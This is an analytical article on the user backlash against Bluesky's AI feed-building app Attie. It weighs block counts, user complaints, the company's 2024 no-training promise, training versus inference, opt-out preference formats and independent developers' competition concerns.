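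A better comparison would be with the people who had heard of Attie by 31 March, but nobody outside the company can easily count them. The share of them who had blocked the profile would be 29% if the news had reached 500,000 people and under 3% if it had reached five million.

The block count does not show what share of users objected to Attie. Users who disliked the idea could also mute the profile, which no outside service can detect, complain in a reply, ignore it or close their accounts. Seven in eight users had never blocked anyone by April 2025, so many people who disapproved of Attie probably didn't think of blocking it, and those who didn't block it can't all be counted as content. The total also includes people who blocked the profile for reasons other than opposition to the app.

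### Reasons for blocking

A block record gives the time of the block but not the reason. Applied Humanism treats the blockers' lack of experience with Attie as a flaw in the count, and it does mean that the blocks don't measure how well the app worked. But people who object to language models on principle don't need to test one before rejecting it, and their blocks are good evidence that they didn't want Attie, even though they had no opinion about the quality of its feeds.

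Some users may have blocked Attie out of habit, without much thought. By April 2025 "AI art" was already a common term in blocklist descriptions, so some people on Bluesky were routinely blocking AI accounts. Others may have believed that blocking Attie would keep their posts out of the app.

Some users also treat blocking as a game. When the White House joined, the comedian Paul F. Tompkins and other popular users urged their followers to block it, and Tompkins called blocking it "weirdly fun". Samaa TV reported that some right-wing users welcomed the blocks and boasted about them. A public leaderboard encourages this because users can see blocks move an account up the ranking. Similar jokes and appeals may have added to Attie's total, especially once users knew it was close behind Vance.

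However, news coverage of the ranking can explain only a small part of the total. Attie already had about 125,000 blocks on 30 March, when the press began reporting the backlash, and gained fewer than 18,000 more by the time of MediaCat's count. Posts on Bluesky itself could have spread the joke earlier. The timestamps in the block records could help settle this, because a sudden burst of blocks after a popular user's appeal would suggest a campaign. Researchers could also compare the blockers with the subscribers to AI blocklists to find out how many had been avoiding AI accounts before Attie existed.

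## What users wrote and how the company answered

Block records don't include reasons, but some replies to Graber's announcement did. People objected to Attie itself, to what it meant for Bluesky and to how the company was spending its time. Graber and Schneider mainly answered that Attie is a separate app and nobody has to use it. That is a good answer to people who feared that the company would force AI on them, but it doesn't address most of the other complaints.

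### Four quoted posts

In the Futurism report *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform’s New AI* (30 March), Tangermann quotes four posts. One user told Graber "Thanks, we're good, no need to explain it further". Another wrote "Cool!" and asked how to block it. A third posted a picture of a woman on a ladder gazing into the distance, supposedly looking for anyone who wanted such an app. The fourth said "we don't want it", which MediaCat also quotes. Although the report quotes only these four posts, Tangermann writes that the news went down badly with "what appears to be the vast majority" of Bluesky's users.

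Four posts can't support that claim. Journalists tend to choose short, funny or angry replies because they are more readable, and people who are content with an announcement seldom reply to it. Bluesky users who liked the idea had another reason to keep quiet, since positive posts about AI tend to be unpopular there, as Gizmodo's *Bluesky Has a New App, and It's All About AI* (2026) pointed out. Quoted replies show what kinds of objection people had. Finding out how common each kind was would require collecting and sorting all the replies, which is possible because they are public, though the result would describe only the people who replied.

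The four posts also give hardly any reasons for rejecting Attie. Most of the explanations come from commentators describing what users felt in general, so the evidence for some objections is much better than for others.

### "We don't want it"

Graber's answer to the fourth post was "then don't use it — it's a separate app". MediaCat took this to mean that Graber was unconcerned about the backlash. But Graber had a point, because someone who ignored Attie in March could go on using Bluesky exactly as before, which isn't true when a company adds an AI assistant to software people already use. Schneider made the same point more gently a few days later in *Conference Takeaways*, writing that plenty of users had told the company they weren't interested in Attie, "and that's ok".

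Graber later went slightly further than "don't use it" and promised to look into ways of respecting the preferences of people who had blocked Attie's profile. This at least partly answered the user who asked how to block Attie. Not using the app doesn't stop it from reading a person's public posts, which users also complained about.

"We don't want it" can also mean that Bluesky as a community shouldn't have such an app. Users' freedom to ignore Attie doesn't answer that objection, because other people will still be using it. The picture of the woman on the ladder is a different criticism, that the app has no audience. The best reply to that would be evidence of demand, and Schneider offered some, mentioning encouraging comments from early testers and thousands of people on the waiting list. These are the company's own claims, and a few thousand sign-ups look small compared with more than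 140,000 blocks, but they are enough to show that some people wanted the app.

The company also did not promise to keep the two apps separate permanently. In AT Protocol's August interview, Schneider said Attie might reach more people as a standalone product or as an extra feature inside Bluesky, "if people want that", but it would not take over the main app. Users could presumably ignore an extra feature, just as they could ignore a separate app. But if Attie became one, "It's a separate app" would no longer be true, and people who had accepted that answer in March would have some reason to feel misled.

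### A refuge from AI

Several commentators say users were angry because they had come to Bluesky to get away from AI. ForkLog writes that many people saw the site as a refuge from networks where AI is everywhere, and that Attie "likely felt like a betrayal". Clubic's French report, *Bluesky lance une IA… et se fait bloquer en masse*, also describes a refuge and a betrayal, but it says the people who took refuge there mainly cared about privacy. Neither article quotes a user who makes this argument. The articles are similar enough that they may share a source, so they shouldn't count as independent observations.

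*The Sanctuary Frame* (Nighthaven, 2026), published the day after the launch, describes how users, especially artists and other creators who had left X, kept repeating that "unlike X, Bluesky doesn't train AI on our posts". According to Nighthaven, repeating this claim about training led people to believe that AI would not touch their work on Bluesky at all. The protocol makes every post public, and nothing in it supports that belief.

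Nighthaven calls such a belief a "sanctuary frame" and argues that people who hold it react about as strongly to a small breach as to a large one. If that is right, explaining that Attie only builds feeds was futile, because it showed that the breach was small when users were objecting to any breach at all. Nighthaven paraphrases a post by one user who was already planning to leave immediately if Bluesky's terms of service ever came to resemble X's.

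The best evidence for this account is that users had tolerated earlier AI tools. Graze, an outside company's feed-building tool, had offered AI filtering for more than a year and raised a million dollars with little reaction. Astral, an AI agent that posts summaries of trends on the network, caused no outcry either. Nighthaven thinks users reacted differently to Attie because of who built it. When the company that runs Bluesky releases an AI product, it signals that this use of public posts is legitimate, and to users who saw Bluesky as a sanctuary, the release looked like "the landlord tearing down the walls".

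A simpler explanation is that far fewer people had heard of Graze or Astral, so fewer could object. If an outside developer launched an AI product with as much publicity as Attie received, a similar outcry would suggest that publicity had accounted for most of the difference, while a mild response would support Nighthaven's explanation.

The argument that Attie is a separate app does little to satisfy people who wanted a refuge, because they objected to Bluesky making an AI product at all. Clubic similarly concludes that the problem was less Attie itself than what it symbolised.

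The company had also encouraged people to see it as an opponent of AI features. The developer dame.is, who has built things on the network full-time for two years, writes in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* that when Attie gained new functions in October, many users dug up 2025 posts in which Bluesky had mocked other technology companies for adding AI that nobody wanted. The developer calls the old posts misguided and concedes that they look hypocritical "on the surface", but thinks that users overreacted and drew false equivalences.

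The answer that Attie is a separate app is partly convincing here, because an optional app is consistent with the 2025 joke if the joke was about companies pushing AI on their customers. But many readers evidently took the posts to mean that Bluesky would stay out of AI. That was an understandable reading, since a company joking about unwanted AI features doesn't usually add that it may release its own AI later.

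### Edit buttons and pictures in messages

Other users thought the company should finish the basic app first. In *Bluesky has launched Attie, AI assistant app powered by Anthropic’s Claude*, a discussion on the product-launch site Product Hunt, Nika reports that many of them answered the presentation with "Just Edit Button– that's all we want". The quote is second-hand and may be Nika's summary of several posts. ForkLog and Clubic both mention another missing feature, sending images in private messages, but neither attributes the complaint to specific users.

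The demand for an edit button shows that some users had long wanted one and saw each new product as a sign that the company wasn't listening, but it reveals little about attitudes to AI. Schneider said in August that the demand had become a meme and that people responded to every launch by asking when the button would arrive. They would presumably have written the same under an announcement about longer videos.

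Schneider, who would also like an edit button, gave two reasons for the delay. The first is abuse. If someone reposts a message and its author then rewrites it, the reposter appears to endorse something they never read. Bluesky would have to choose between notifying people of changes and showing earlier versions. The second is that the work competes with other improvements, such as search, trending topics and video. Schneider also recalled that when a colleague asked users about the button in a post some months earlier, about 40% wanted it, 40% thought it would be a disaster and 20% didn't care. The percentages are rough because they include only people who saw the post and chose to answer, but they make it doubtful that an edit button was all that users wanted.

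The company had also kept working on the main app. Clubic lists encrypted messaging, a dislike button and private bookmarks among the app's recent additions. In August, Schneider said that six months of work had put most of the basics in good shape.

Making Attie a separate app doesn't answer a complaint about priorities, because Bluesky pays for both products from the same funds and the people who build Attie could have been working on the main app. How much this matters depends on the size of Graber's team. A handful of people would hardly have delayed the edit button, which was held up partly because Bluesky hadn't decided how it should work.

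People who like AI can share this objection. half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026), by a developer who works on open-source AI tools, calls Attie "the wrong product for the best funded atproto company to build". Being free not to use Attie doesn't answer this criticism, which is about what the company chose to build.

### Where the company was heading

The suspicion that Bluesky was following a trend is easiest to find among outsiders. In the discussion that Nika started, Rohan Chaubey wrote that the company seemed to be "chasing shiny object syndrome while ignoring basic user needs", and Arnold Oshenye, who uses Claude in several products, also thought it was chasing a trend. Neither indicated that they use Bluesky. According to Nika, Bluesky's users also complained that the platform was starting to copy X, because Attie reads and interprets posts much as X's assistant Grok does. Nika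 adds, without giving a source, that management hoped Attie would help Bluesky pass 100 million users.

Graber gave the company's answer in the launch essay on The Liquid Frontier, pointing out that Bluesky's founding charter commits it to developing technologies for "open and decentralized public conversation" and to getting large numbers of people to use them. The charter doesn't limit the company to running an app for short posts. The developer at dame.is argues from the same history that people misjudge Bluesky when they see it as a replacement for Twitter. The developer sees the Atmosphere as the real goal, and the app most people call Bluesky as only its largest example so far.

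This is historically correct, but most users joined an app, and many have little interest in the standard behind it. Schneider said that some respond to any company announcement about the wider Atmosphere with "just don't mess up Bluesky". Attie's being separate does not reassure these users, because it confirms that the company is working on something other than the app they use.

Later events gave them more to worry about. The Desk's *Bluesky CEO wants to break social platform's progressive reputation* (2026) reported in August that Schneider hoped to attract people with a wider range of opinions while still letting existing users control what they see. In October, heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) observed that the company preferred to advertise Attie's new functions on X rather than to its own users. Attie's Bluesky account also posted about the update, but people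 who had blocked the account wouldn't have seen the post while logged in.

A growing company has to advertise where people aren't yet its customers, and the reception in March may explain why Bluesky would look for an audience elsewhere. But this would understandably look bad to someone who had left X partly because of its AI policy.

### Objections to AI itself

Many users may have rejected Attie because of language models' effects on artists, workers or the environment, but the sources contain little evidence of this. Futurism, MediaCat and ForkLog quote no replies that make the argument. The account of Mashable's report in *New Bluesky AI only slightly less unpopular than JD Vance* says users denounced the company's investment in generative AI, but doesn't give their reasons. Nighthaven refers to artists who wanted to protect their work, and Schneider acknowledged in August that people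 were pushing back against AI's use of resources. None of these sources mentions jobs.

One of Graber's two responses to the general hostility was to reshare a post in which another user claimed that people "on the left" were being "shortsighted" about AI. The user wrote that "'hope it goes away' doesn't have a great track record as a strategy" for people who want a say in how society uses a new technology. Futurism interpreted the reshare as Graber telling users that their resentment was wrong and that they should embrace AI.

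The reshared argument is partly reasonable. If everyone with misgivings about AI refuses to touch it, people without misgivings will decide how it develops. But it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome Attie. Critics can also try to influence AI through laws, lawsuits, union contracts or a refusal to buy it, and blocking a company's AI product is a small form of that refusal. The post also assumes that the critics were ignoring AI in the hope that it would vanish, when they were arguing about it with the person in charge. Coming from an executive, the reply was probably bound to annoy unhappy users.

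After the criticism had spread, Graber wrote a second, more conciliatory response, saying that the company had heard the concerns and that its goal was "to give people greater control, not to generate content". This addressed the fear that Attie would fill Bluesky with machine-written posts, and it was accurate in March, when the app only selected posts by other people. It did not address the objection that AI companies trained their models on artists' work without permission.

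Schneider repeated this position more strongly in August, saying that AI isn't creative "in any way" and that Bluesky should use it to analyse content, not make it. Seven weeks later the company announced that Attie could make games, quizzes and websites. Users who had taken the earlier statements at face value could fairly complain that the company had changed its position. Games, quizzes and websites are arguably software, and Graber and Schneider may have meant only posts and pictures by "content", but that defence is weak at best for a personality quiz written by a language model.

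Schneider largely agreed with the critics about the environment. Schneider said the AI industry was "overbuilding, overscaling, overdoing it" and that Bluesky wanted to use the technology sustainably, but didn't explain what that would involve or how much energy Attie used. Attie ran on Claude, so much of its energy use was presumably in data centres that Bluesky didn't control.

Telling critics "then don't use it" doesn't address any of these harms, because the harms don't depend on whether the critics use the app.

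### The case for Attie

Ben Werdmuller made the most persuasive defence in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, a comment on TechCrunch's launch report posted on Werdmuller's own site. Werdmuller considers AI the least interesting part of Attie, because it is only there to make things simpler for people who don't want to write code or deal with the details. It matters more to Werdmuller that more people can decide what they see. X users have to accept the algorithm they are given, even if the platform's owner is using it to promote an ideology. People on an open network can replace the algorithm, but Werdmuller writes that "accessibility is openness too", because that freedom is worth little to people who lack the skills to use it.

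This argument is stronger than a reminder that Attie is optional, because it gives a reason for the app to exist. It also partly answers the complaint about priorities, since making feeds easier to build improves something Bluesky already offers. Werdmuller acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that Graze and Surf already let people build feeds without code. Werdmuller has used Surf to make a feed of newsrooms that cover the United States. Attie therefore offers a different way to build feeds, which may suit people who find the existing tools too fiddly.

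Two of the people whose views Nighthaven summarises were unconvinced. One found the talk of AI "democratizing" things corny, arguing that people who haven't learned a skill are not an oppressed group. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but software that saves people from having to learn to program can still be useful, since most never will. The other, who attended the conference, pointed out that Attie is for people with little technical knowledge, and thought such people tend to be especially wary of misinformation from AI. If so, the people with the most to gain from the app would be among the least willing to try it.

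Developers were friendlier. Nighthaven reports that within hours of the announcement some had tried Attie, built feeds and posted screenshots, and that one had used it to make a feed about Attie. The developer at dame.is argues more broadly that AI coding tools probably saved Bluesky's original mission, because without them too few people would have built apps for the Atmosphere. That is a good reason for Bluesky's users to hesitate before rejecting AI altogether, but a weaker reason to want Attie, since developers can use other coding tools. The same writer also admits that after seven months Attie had fulfilled neither the best hopes for it nor the worst fears.

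However, many of the early testers could already program. Users who couldn't code and had never made a feed would have been a better test of Werdmuller's argument, but few of them probably had access in March.

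## Whether Attie breaks Bluesky's promise about posts and AI

In November 2024, Bluesky said it would not train generative AI on users' posts, and nothing known about Attie suggests that it does. Many users remembered a broader promise to keep AI away from their posts, and they took Attie as proof that Bluesky had broken it. Attie can read the public posts of people who have never used it, and by late 2026 Bluesky did not appear to have given them a way to refuse.

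### The promise of November 2024

Bluesky made the promise in a post on Friday 15 November 2024. Engadget's *The suddenly hot Bluesky says it won’t train AI on your posts* notes that X's new terms, which allowed X's outside partners to train AI on posts there, took effect the same day. Bluesky wrote that many artists had made their home on its site and that it had heard their concerns about other platforms. It said, "We do not use any of your content to train generative AI", and that it had "no intention of doing so". The post was also good publicity for Bluesky, which had gained its 16 millionth user that morning, according to Digital Trends (2024).

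In a follow-up post, the company told users that AI already helped sort posts for moderation, which spared human moderators some of the harmful material, and helped run Discover, the feed of posts from across the network. The promise covered only the use of posts to train generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures. Bluesky could train a program on people's likes to recommend posts without breaking the promise.

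"No intention" also describes a plan, which Bluesky could change. The company didn't say how long the promise would last or commit to asking users first. Later accounts described the promise less precisely. In March 2026 Futurism said it was about "scraping" posts to train AI models. Scraping means collecting data in bulk with a program, which any feed builder has to do in some form, so a reader who knew only this version could easily conclude that Attie had broken the promise just by collecting posts.

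Bluesky also could not make promises for anyone else. That May, Bluesky (2024) had told users in the app's privacy policy that their posts are public. Bhaskar (2024) quotes a company spokesperson, Emily Liu, conceding that outsiders could still collect posts. Liu compared the situation to robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated visitors should leave alone. Those visitors can ignore it. The company was discussing how to get outsiders to respect users' wishes.

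X's written rules were stricter with outsiders. X let its partners train AI on posts but threatened to charge $15,000 to any account caught viewing a million of them in a day. On Bluesky, a program could collect a million posts for free, and eleven days after Bluesky made its promise, users learned that someone had done so.

### A million posts on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2024 the developer Daniel van Strien announced a dataset of one million Bluesky posts on Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share models and data. According to Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, it contained the text of the posts, data about them and details of attached media, including the descriptions people write for users who can't see a picture. Van Strien took it all from the firehose, the public stream that Bluesky apps depend on.

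Furious users accused Van Strien of theft and of violating their privacy, often with profanity, and AI researchers felt unwelcome on the site afterward. Van Strien withdrew the dataset, but this had little practical effect because anyone could collect the same posts again. 80 Level's *AI & Machine Learning Models May Be Training on Your Bluesky Posts* reported that datasets containing hundreds of millions of posts were also online.

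None of this broke Bluesky's promise, because Bluesky hadn't made the datasets. The protesters were angry that nobody had asked them, and they cared little which organisation was responsible. They made much the same complaint about Attie sixteen months later.

*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* treats the dataset as a problem for any site that publishes pages openly, and discusses ways for people to opt out. A company called Spawning runs a Do Not Train registry with more than 1.5 billion entries, which the makers of several models, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, have respected. The name alludes to Do Not Track, a less successful scheme from 2009 that let people ask websites not to track them across the web. Advertisers had no incentive to comply, and few did. Most such schemes also work best when one rule covers a whole website. On a social network,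 some people may be happy to contribute to AI research while others are appalled by it, so a collector would have to check each author's wishes.

### Training, reading and storing

The claim that Attie trains on posts spread quickly. In a Lemmy forum discussion of Tangermann's report, a user called Katherine asked for a way to opt out, arguing that not using the app wouldn't help "because it's still training all the posts on Claude". Another user replied that Attie was a separate app and wouldn't affect people who didn't use it. Katherine answered that Attie must train on conversations because it summarises them while building a feed.

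Both sides were partly right. Attie can affect people who don't use it, because it can access their posts. But a model can summarise a post without training on it.

To train a model, its developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting text. Whatever the model learns from a post is spread across those weights, can influence its answers to anyone, and is very hard to remove. Using a finished model to read a post, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. A program includes the post in a request, the model returns a summary or a score, and nothing carries over to the next request.

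Storing a post is also a separate act, which a company can do with or without a language model. A company that keeps everything its model reads could later decide to train on it.

Attie performs inference, since Claude has to read the user's request, but it is less clear how often Claude reads other people's posts. The developer snarfed, who runs a service that copies posts between Bluesky and other networks, told a worried user that, as snarfed understood Attie, Claude doesn't read or search posts directly but writes code that runs as an ordinary feed. Someone asked how snarfed could know this. Another participant pointed out that Attie also seems to summarise feeds, which would mean sending at least some of the posts to Claude.

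The second participant was probably right, because a model can't summarise posts it hasn't received. The arrival of Quests in July made this even more likely, since it is hard to see how Claude could answer an open question about what people are saying without reading some of their posts. Claude needn't read every post, because ordinary software can first find the relevant ones, such as those about marine biology.

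### Does Attie train Claude?

In *Anthropic Updates Privacy Policy to Train AI on Claude User Data*, diggan reports that Anthropic began training Claude on conversations from personal accounts on 28 September 2025, unless the account holder switched the setting off. People who had heard about this change could understandably assume that Attie's requests would also be used for training. But the change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, which individuals use, and not to business customers.

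Attie calls Claude from its own servers, which makes Bluesky a business customer of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not cover the data that such customers' apps send, and it names the customer as the data's "controller", the European legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a record of changes to the policy, notes that the version in force since 8 July 2026 also excludes data that Anthropic processes for enterprise customers.

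The claim that Attie trains Claude on everyone's posts is very probably false. The change that let Anthropic train on personal conversations doesn't cover the posts Attie sends, and Bluesky still says it doesn't train AI on user data. leafplaza, a blogger on the network, asks what evidence supports Bluesky's statement. Outsiders can't inspect what either company does with the text, but the people making the accusation have no evidence of training either.

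Anthropic also wouldn't need Attie to train Claude on Bluesky posts, because it could collect them from the public stream like anyone else. Anthropic says in its *Model Training Notice* that it may incidentally process personal data about people who have never signed up for its services. Claude may have learned from some Bluesky posts before Attie existed, and it might do so again even if Bluesky closed the app.

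Much less is known about storage. Cape (2026), a phone company that markets itself on privacy, reports that Anthropic deletes business customers' conversations within 30 days but keeps anything they submit as feedback for up to five years. Some customers can negotiate an agreement that Anthropic will store nothing. If Attie is on the standard terms, a copy of a post could remain on Anthropic's systems for weeks after its author deleted it from Bluesky. Bluesky may also keep copies.

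leafplaza asks what Attie stores, where, for how long and who can see it, and whether people can have their data removed under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The post mentions that Ireland's regulator had opened an investigation into X's assistant Grok over its handling of personal data, though it concedes that the Grok case also involved deepfakes. These questions deserved more attention than the rumour about training. The GDPR applies to personal data even when it is public, so Bluesky can't answer them just by pointing out that anyone can read the posts.

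### People who never use Attie

Attie users can decide whether a better feed is worth letting an AI system see their posts, but the people whose posts appear in that feed haven't made that choice. Bluesky's existing settings do little to help them.

Blocking Attie doesn't stop it from reading posts, which is why leafplaza calls blocking "futile". Users can also hide their accounts from people who aren't logged in, but Bluesky tells them that this setting will only "discourage" apps from showing the account, that other apps may ignore it, and that it doesn't make the account private. *Bluesky Firehose Explained* (wiert.me, 2026) explains that the setting is only a suggestion to the software that displays posts, so an app that reads the firehose can still get everything. Users who want to keep new posts away from Attie have to stop posting in public.

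snarfed's answer was that companies, governments and archivists have always been able to read public posts, on Bluesky and elsewhere. This is true and worth knowing, but it doesn't settle whether they should. One person in the same discussion accepted that others were collecting the posts and wasn't particularly concerned about Attie in its current form. This person was nevertheless thinking of no longer copying posts to Bluesky from the fediverse, a group of independently run social networks, because Bluesky's developers seemed to believe that "you can just do things with other people's data".

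The complaint is weaker against Attie's feeds than against Quests. Keyword feeds and search engines also use posts without permission, and few people mind. When Attie puts a post in a feed, it also brings the author readers, which is usually why people post publicly. Quests is harder to defend this way because it can turn dozens of people's posts into a summary whose readers never visit the originals. According to Begeek, the move into search is also meant to help Bluesky find new sources of income. If so, people may be supplying material for a paid product they never agreed to contribute to.

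### User Intents

Bluesky had already proposed a partial solution in March 2025, called User Intents for Data Reuse. It would let each user record whether others may reuse their public data. Fediverse Report lists four categories: generative AI, "bridging" (copying posts to other networks), bulk datasets and public archives. A user's choices would apply to their whole account and to every app on the AT Protocol. Compliance would be voluntary, although the proposal, as quoted by Slashdot, says companies that build AI training sets "are expected to respect this intent when they see it".

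Some users thought Bluesky was preparing to hand over their posts. BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* quotes one who wrote "Oh, hell no!" and begged the company not to cave. Graber replied that AI companies were already scraping Bluesky, because "everything on Bluesky is public like a website is public", and that the proposal was meant to set rules for those companies.

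The writer Molly White also thought the critics had misunderstood, and called User Intents a good proposal. White thought its weakness was that it relied on scrapers to act in good faith, when some AI companies had already ignored robots.txt or used pirated material. But White still considered such signals a sound technical foundation to which others could add enforcement. That seems right, because a company that ignores a recorded refusal can't later claim that it didn't know.

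Bluesky can only ask outside scrapers to respect a user's preference about AI, but it controls Attie and could program it to comply.

The default would matter more than the setting itself. ATmosphere Report (2025) observes that most people never change a default, which gives whoever chooses it a great deal of power. Bluesky proposed to leave every preference "undefined" until the user made a choice, so each project would have to decide how to treat users who hadn't chosen. If Attie treated an undefined preference as permission, it would lose only the posts of the few users determined enough to opt out, whereas treating it as refusal would leave Attie with very little to read.

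### A more detailed set of preferences

The proposal also put all uses of generative AI under a single heading. A photographer who wanted AI search tools to find their pictures but not to train on them had no way to record that. Nick Gerakines, a developer who posts as ngerakines, published a more detailed format in early April 2026, about a week after Attie's launch. The post doesn't mention Attie, but the categories fit the dispute well:

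- **Training** covers any use of posts to change a model.
- **Inference** covers giving posts to a finished model to read.
- **Synthetic content** means new material derived from someone's posts, such as an imitation of their style.
- **Embedding** means turning posts into lists of numbers so that software can find others with a similar meaning. Bluesky's proposal had left this out of its AI category.

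For each category, users can allow the use, refuse it or leave the question open. They can also make exceptions for a particular company or type of record. Suppose a user refuses both training and inference in general but allows inference for Attie. If Attie followed the format, it would look first for a rule about itself, then for one about posts, then for the user's general preference. It would find the exception and could send the user's posts to Claude. The refusal of training would still apply, because an exception changes only the categories it mentions.

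Exceptions identify a company by its account or web address, so a user could refuse Anthropic and say nothing about Bluesky. If Bluesky then sends that user's post to a model run by Anthropic, as is likely to happen, the format doesn't specify whether Bluesky or Anthropic is using the post.

In the discussion of *Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* (ngerakines, 2026), the request to add the format to a shared collection, another developer, musicjunkieg, questioned whether the line between training and inference would still make sense in 12 to 18 months, and preferred categories based on purpose, such as scientific use or fiction. Another participant, sposth, wanted people to be able to attach preferences to individual posts and pictures, because others often share them from accounts that have no right to set those preferences. sposth also urged the group to be realistic about whether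 AI developers would take any notice. Aaron Steven White considers the format "definitely an improvement" on Bluesky's proposal, but doubts that adding categories can solve the underlying problem.

### What was in place by late 2026

Gerakines's format entered the shared collection on 25 April 2026, which made it easier for developers to adopt but didn't oblige anyone to follow it. A few people had already tried it. *Preferences* (filae, 2026), an early set of preferences published on 6 April, belonged to an AI agent's account and allowed training.

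Bluesky's own proposal had made less progress, and snarfed wrote in the discussion of Gerakines's format that it had "stalled within Bluesky PBC". There is a working demonstration, and in *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo*, bnewbold.net connects it to similar work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. At least one developer also planned to add the preferences to another site. *user_intents_prompt.md* contains instructions for doing so, apparently meant for an AI coding tool.

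After the backlash, Graber made an offer that was more directly about Attie. In the statement reproduced in *New Bluesky AI only slightly less unpopular than JD Vance*, she wrote that the company would "look into ways to take into account the preferences" of people who had blocked the app's profile. This would be easy, at least for direct blocks, because Attie could look up who had blocked it and discard their posts before sending anything to Claude.

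Blocks are ambiguous, though. Some people blocked Attie as a joke, and others may only have wanted to hide its announcements and would be glad to have their posts appear in more feeds. A separate setting would be clearer. Treating blocks as refusals would still have been a sensible temporary measure, since leaving out the posts of someone who blocked Attie as a joke does little harm. It isn't clear whether Bluesky ever acted on the offer.

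Graber's statement also mentioned progress towards private accounts. Chen reported in October that support for private data on the AT Protocol was in an early test version, with a release planned by the end of 2026. Private accounts would protect people better than any statement of preferences, because Attie couldn't read a private post unless someone gave it access. But they wouldn't protect posts that others had already copied, and they would be of little use to an artist who needs strangers to find their work.

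### The wording and the expectation

On the available evidence, Attie doesn't break the promise Bluesky made in 2024. Bluesky would break it by training a text-generating model on users' posts, or by allowing Anthropic to do so on its behalf. The promise didn't cover sending posts to a model that has already been trained. It also didn't rule out using a model trained on other people's work, which is what some users objected to most. One post reproduced alongside Graber's statement called all such technology "built on theft", and its author would presumably have rejected Attie even if Claude had never been given any Bluesky posts.

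It was still reasonable for users to expect a choice before Bluesky's own AI product began reading their posts. Bluesky made its promise to artists who were worried about AI, on the day X's new terms took effect, and it benefited when they concluded that their work would be safer there. They were wrong to think that Bluesky used no AI, since the company had told them it did. But in March 2025 it accepted the case for giving users a choice when it proposed User Intents. A year later it launched Attie, and only afterwards offered to look into respecting the wishes of people who had blocked Attie.

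## What independent developers objected to

The developers who complained after the conference in Vancouver were more worried about competition than about Attie being an AI product, which was what people mostly attacked online. These developers build apps on the AT Protocol, and Bluesky had just shown a product that did much the same job as one of theirs.

### In the conference hall

People in the hall received Attie better than those replying online, at least at first. Nighthaven mentions a tester in Montreal who promptly used it to find regional topics that people were discussing in French. Another attendee, in *ATmosphere Conf 2026* (2026), listed the launch among the highlights of the talks. Schneider recalled in *Conference Takeaways* that the audience was "genuinely interested" and started using the test version straight away.

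Others were alarmed. Mathew Lowry, who helped organise the conference's science day, writes in *We can just do things* (2026) that the launch "changed the conference vibe for me on the spot". Lowry had a beer with the chief executive of Graze, the small company whose feed-building tool Attie resembled, and spent the rest of the evening "discombobulated". After reading other people's reactions, Lowry no longer knew what to think. The developer at dame.is, an early tester of the prototype, also remembers the community struggling with mixed feelings for days.

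These accounts don't contradict each other, since people can enjoy a demonstration and worry about its consequences afterwards. They are good evidence of what Bluesky showed and how particular people reacted, but not of what most of the 363 people in the room thought. The writers also had interests in the matter. Schneider runs Bluesky, and Lowry discloses in *Building energy in the Atmosphere* that the makers of another app in the ecosystem paid for the trip.

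### Trezy's argument

Trezy made the fullest case against the presentation, but did not object to Attie's aim of letting people who can't program build feeds. Trezy is building Cartridge.dev, a games database on the protocol, and has worked in developer relations, supporting outside programmers who build on a company's platform.

Independent developers objected to how Bluesky had treated Graze. Graber and Frazee began their talk by praising outside projects, including Graze's feed builder and Standard.site, a format for longer articles that three publishing apps had agreed on. Frazee then demonstrated Attie by having it build a custom feed, which was Graze's core business, and then a new way to display Standard.site articles. Graze had sponsored the conference and was trying to raise money at the time. According to Trezy, Graze had known only that Bluesky was doing "something interesting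 with AI".

Trezy said the presentation "made the entire ecosystem look unfundable". Bluesky has $100 million and has shown that it will launch a rival to a partner's product minutes after praising it. Trezy argued that investors who see this will assume Bluesky could copy any successful app on the protocol, so they will invest elsewhere, and founders will stop risking their careers in the ecosystem.

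Developers call this kind of copying "Sherlocking", after Apple's search program Sherlock, which in 2002 took over the functions of a small company's program, Watson. Trezy quotes Ricardo Méndez, who co-organised the conference's session for founders and funders, as saying that most platforms do it eventually but that doing it so early looks like "a failed marshmallow test". In that experiment, a child who resists eating one marshmallow gets a second. The comparison is a good one. Bluesky needs outside developers more than an established platform does, because an open protocol has little point if only one company builds on it.

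### Was Attie a rival to Graze?

Bluesky had far more money than Graze, although it had presumably spent some of the $100 million by the time of the conference. In a statement about the funding, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Bluesky Raised $100M a Year Ago* (2026), Bluesky said it had been expanding its team since the money came in. Graze's only reported funding was $1 million, raised in the same month as Bluesky's, according to GeekWire. By August 2026 Graze had two employees.

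Trezy exaggerated Graze's part in the conference, though, by writing that its sponsorship had "paid for all of us to be there". Boris Mann, the lead organiser, said on Off Protocol's *Slowly, Then Quickly*, a podcast hosted by a Bluesky employee, that Bluesky was the title sponsor and had also funded Mann to put on the event. That support makes Bluesky look less like a company that wanted to crush the developers around it, although it doesn't excuse giving Graze so little warning.

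Attie and Graze overlapped in how people made feeds. Graze has its own AI chatbot that drafts a feed for users who don't want to build one by hand, according to *Devin Gaffney wants to overthrow the algorithm*, Jackson-Glidden's profile of Graze's co-founder and chief executive. But much of Graze's business begins once a feed exists. It lets feed owners sell advertising and takes 30% of the sales. Its customers include a San Francisco news site and the music store Bandcamp, which use feeds to reach an audience. Attie's first version made feeds for one person to read inside Attie, so a publisher could not have replaced Graze with it in March.

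Graze had reason to fear Attie's planned expansion into the main Bluesky app, where Attie's feeds would compete directly with feeds built in Graze. Bluesky hadn't decided whether to charge for Attie, but with $100 million, it could afford to give away the kind of product Graze relied on for income.

Mike Masnick, who sits on Bluesky's board, wrote on Techdirt in April that the company may have done Attie "an injustice" by presenting it as a feed generator, when several good ones already existed. Masnick had been testing a more advanced version and had used it to build a personal news page that combined Bluesky posts with Techdirt articles and summarised what he had missed during a day's hiking. A board member can be expected to speak well of the product, but his defence also supports Trezy's complaint, because Bluesky was developing something more distinctive but chose to launch with the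 one function that a sponsor was already selling.

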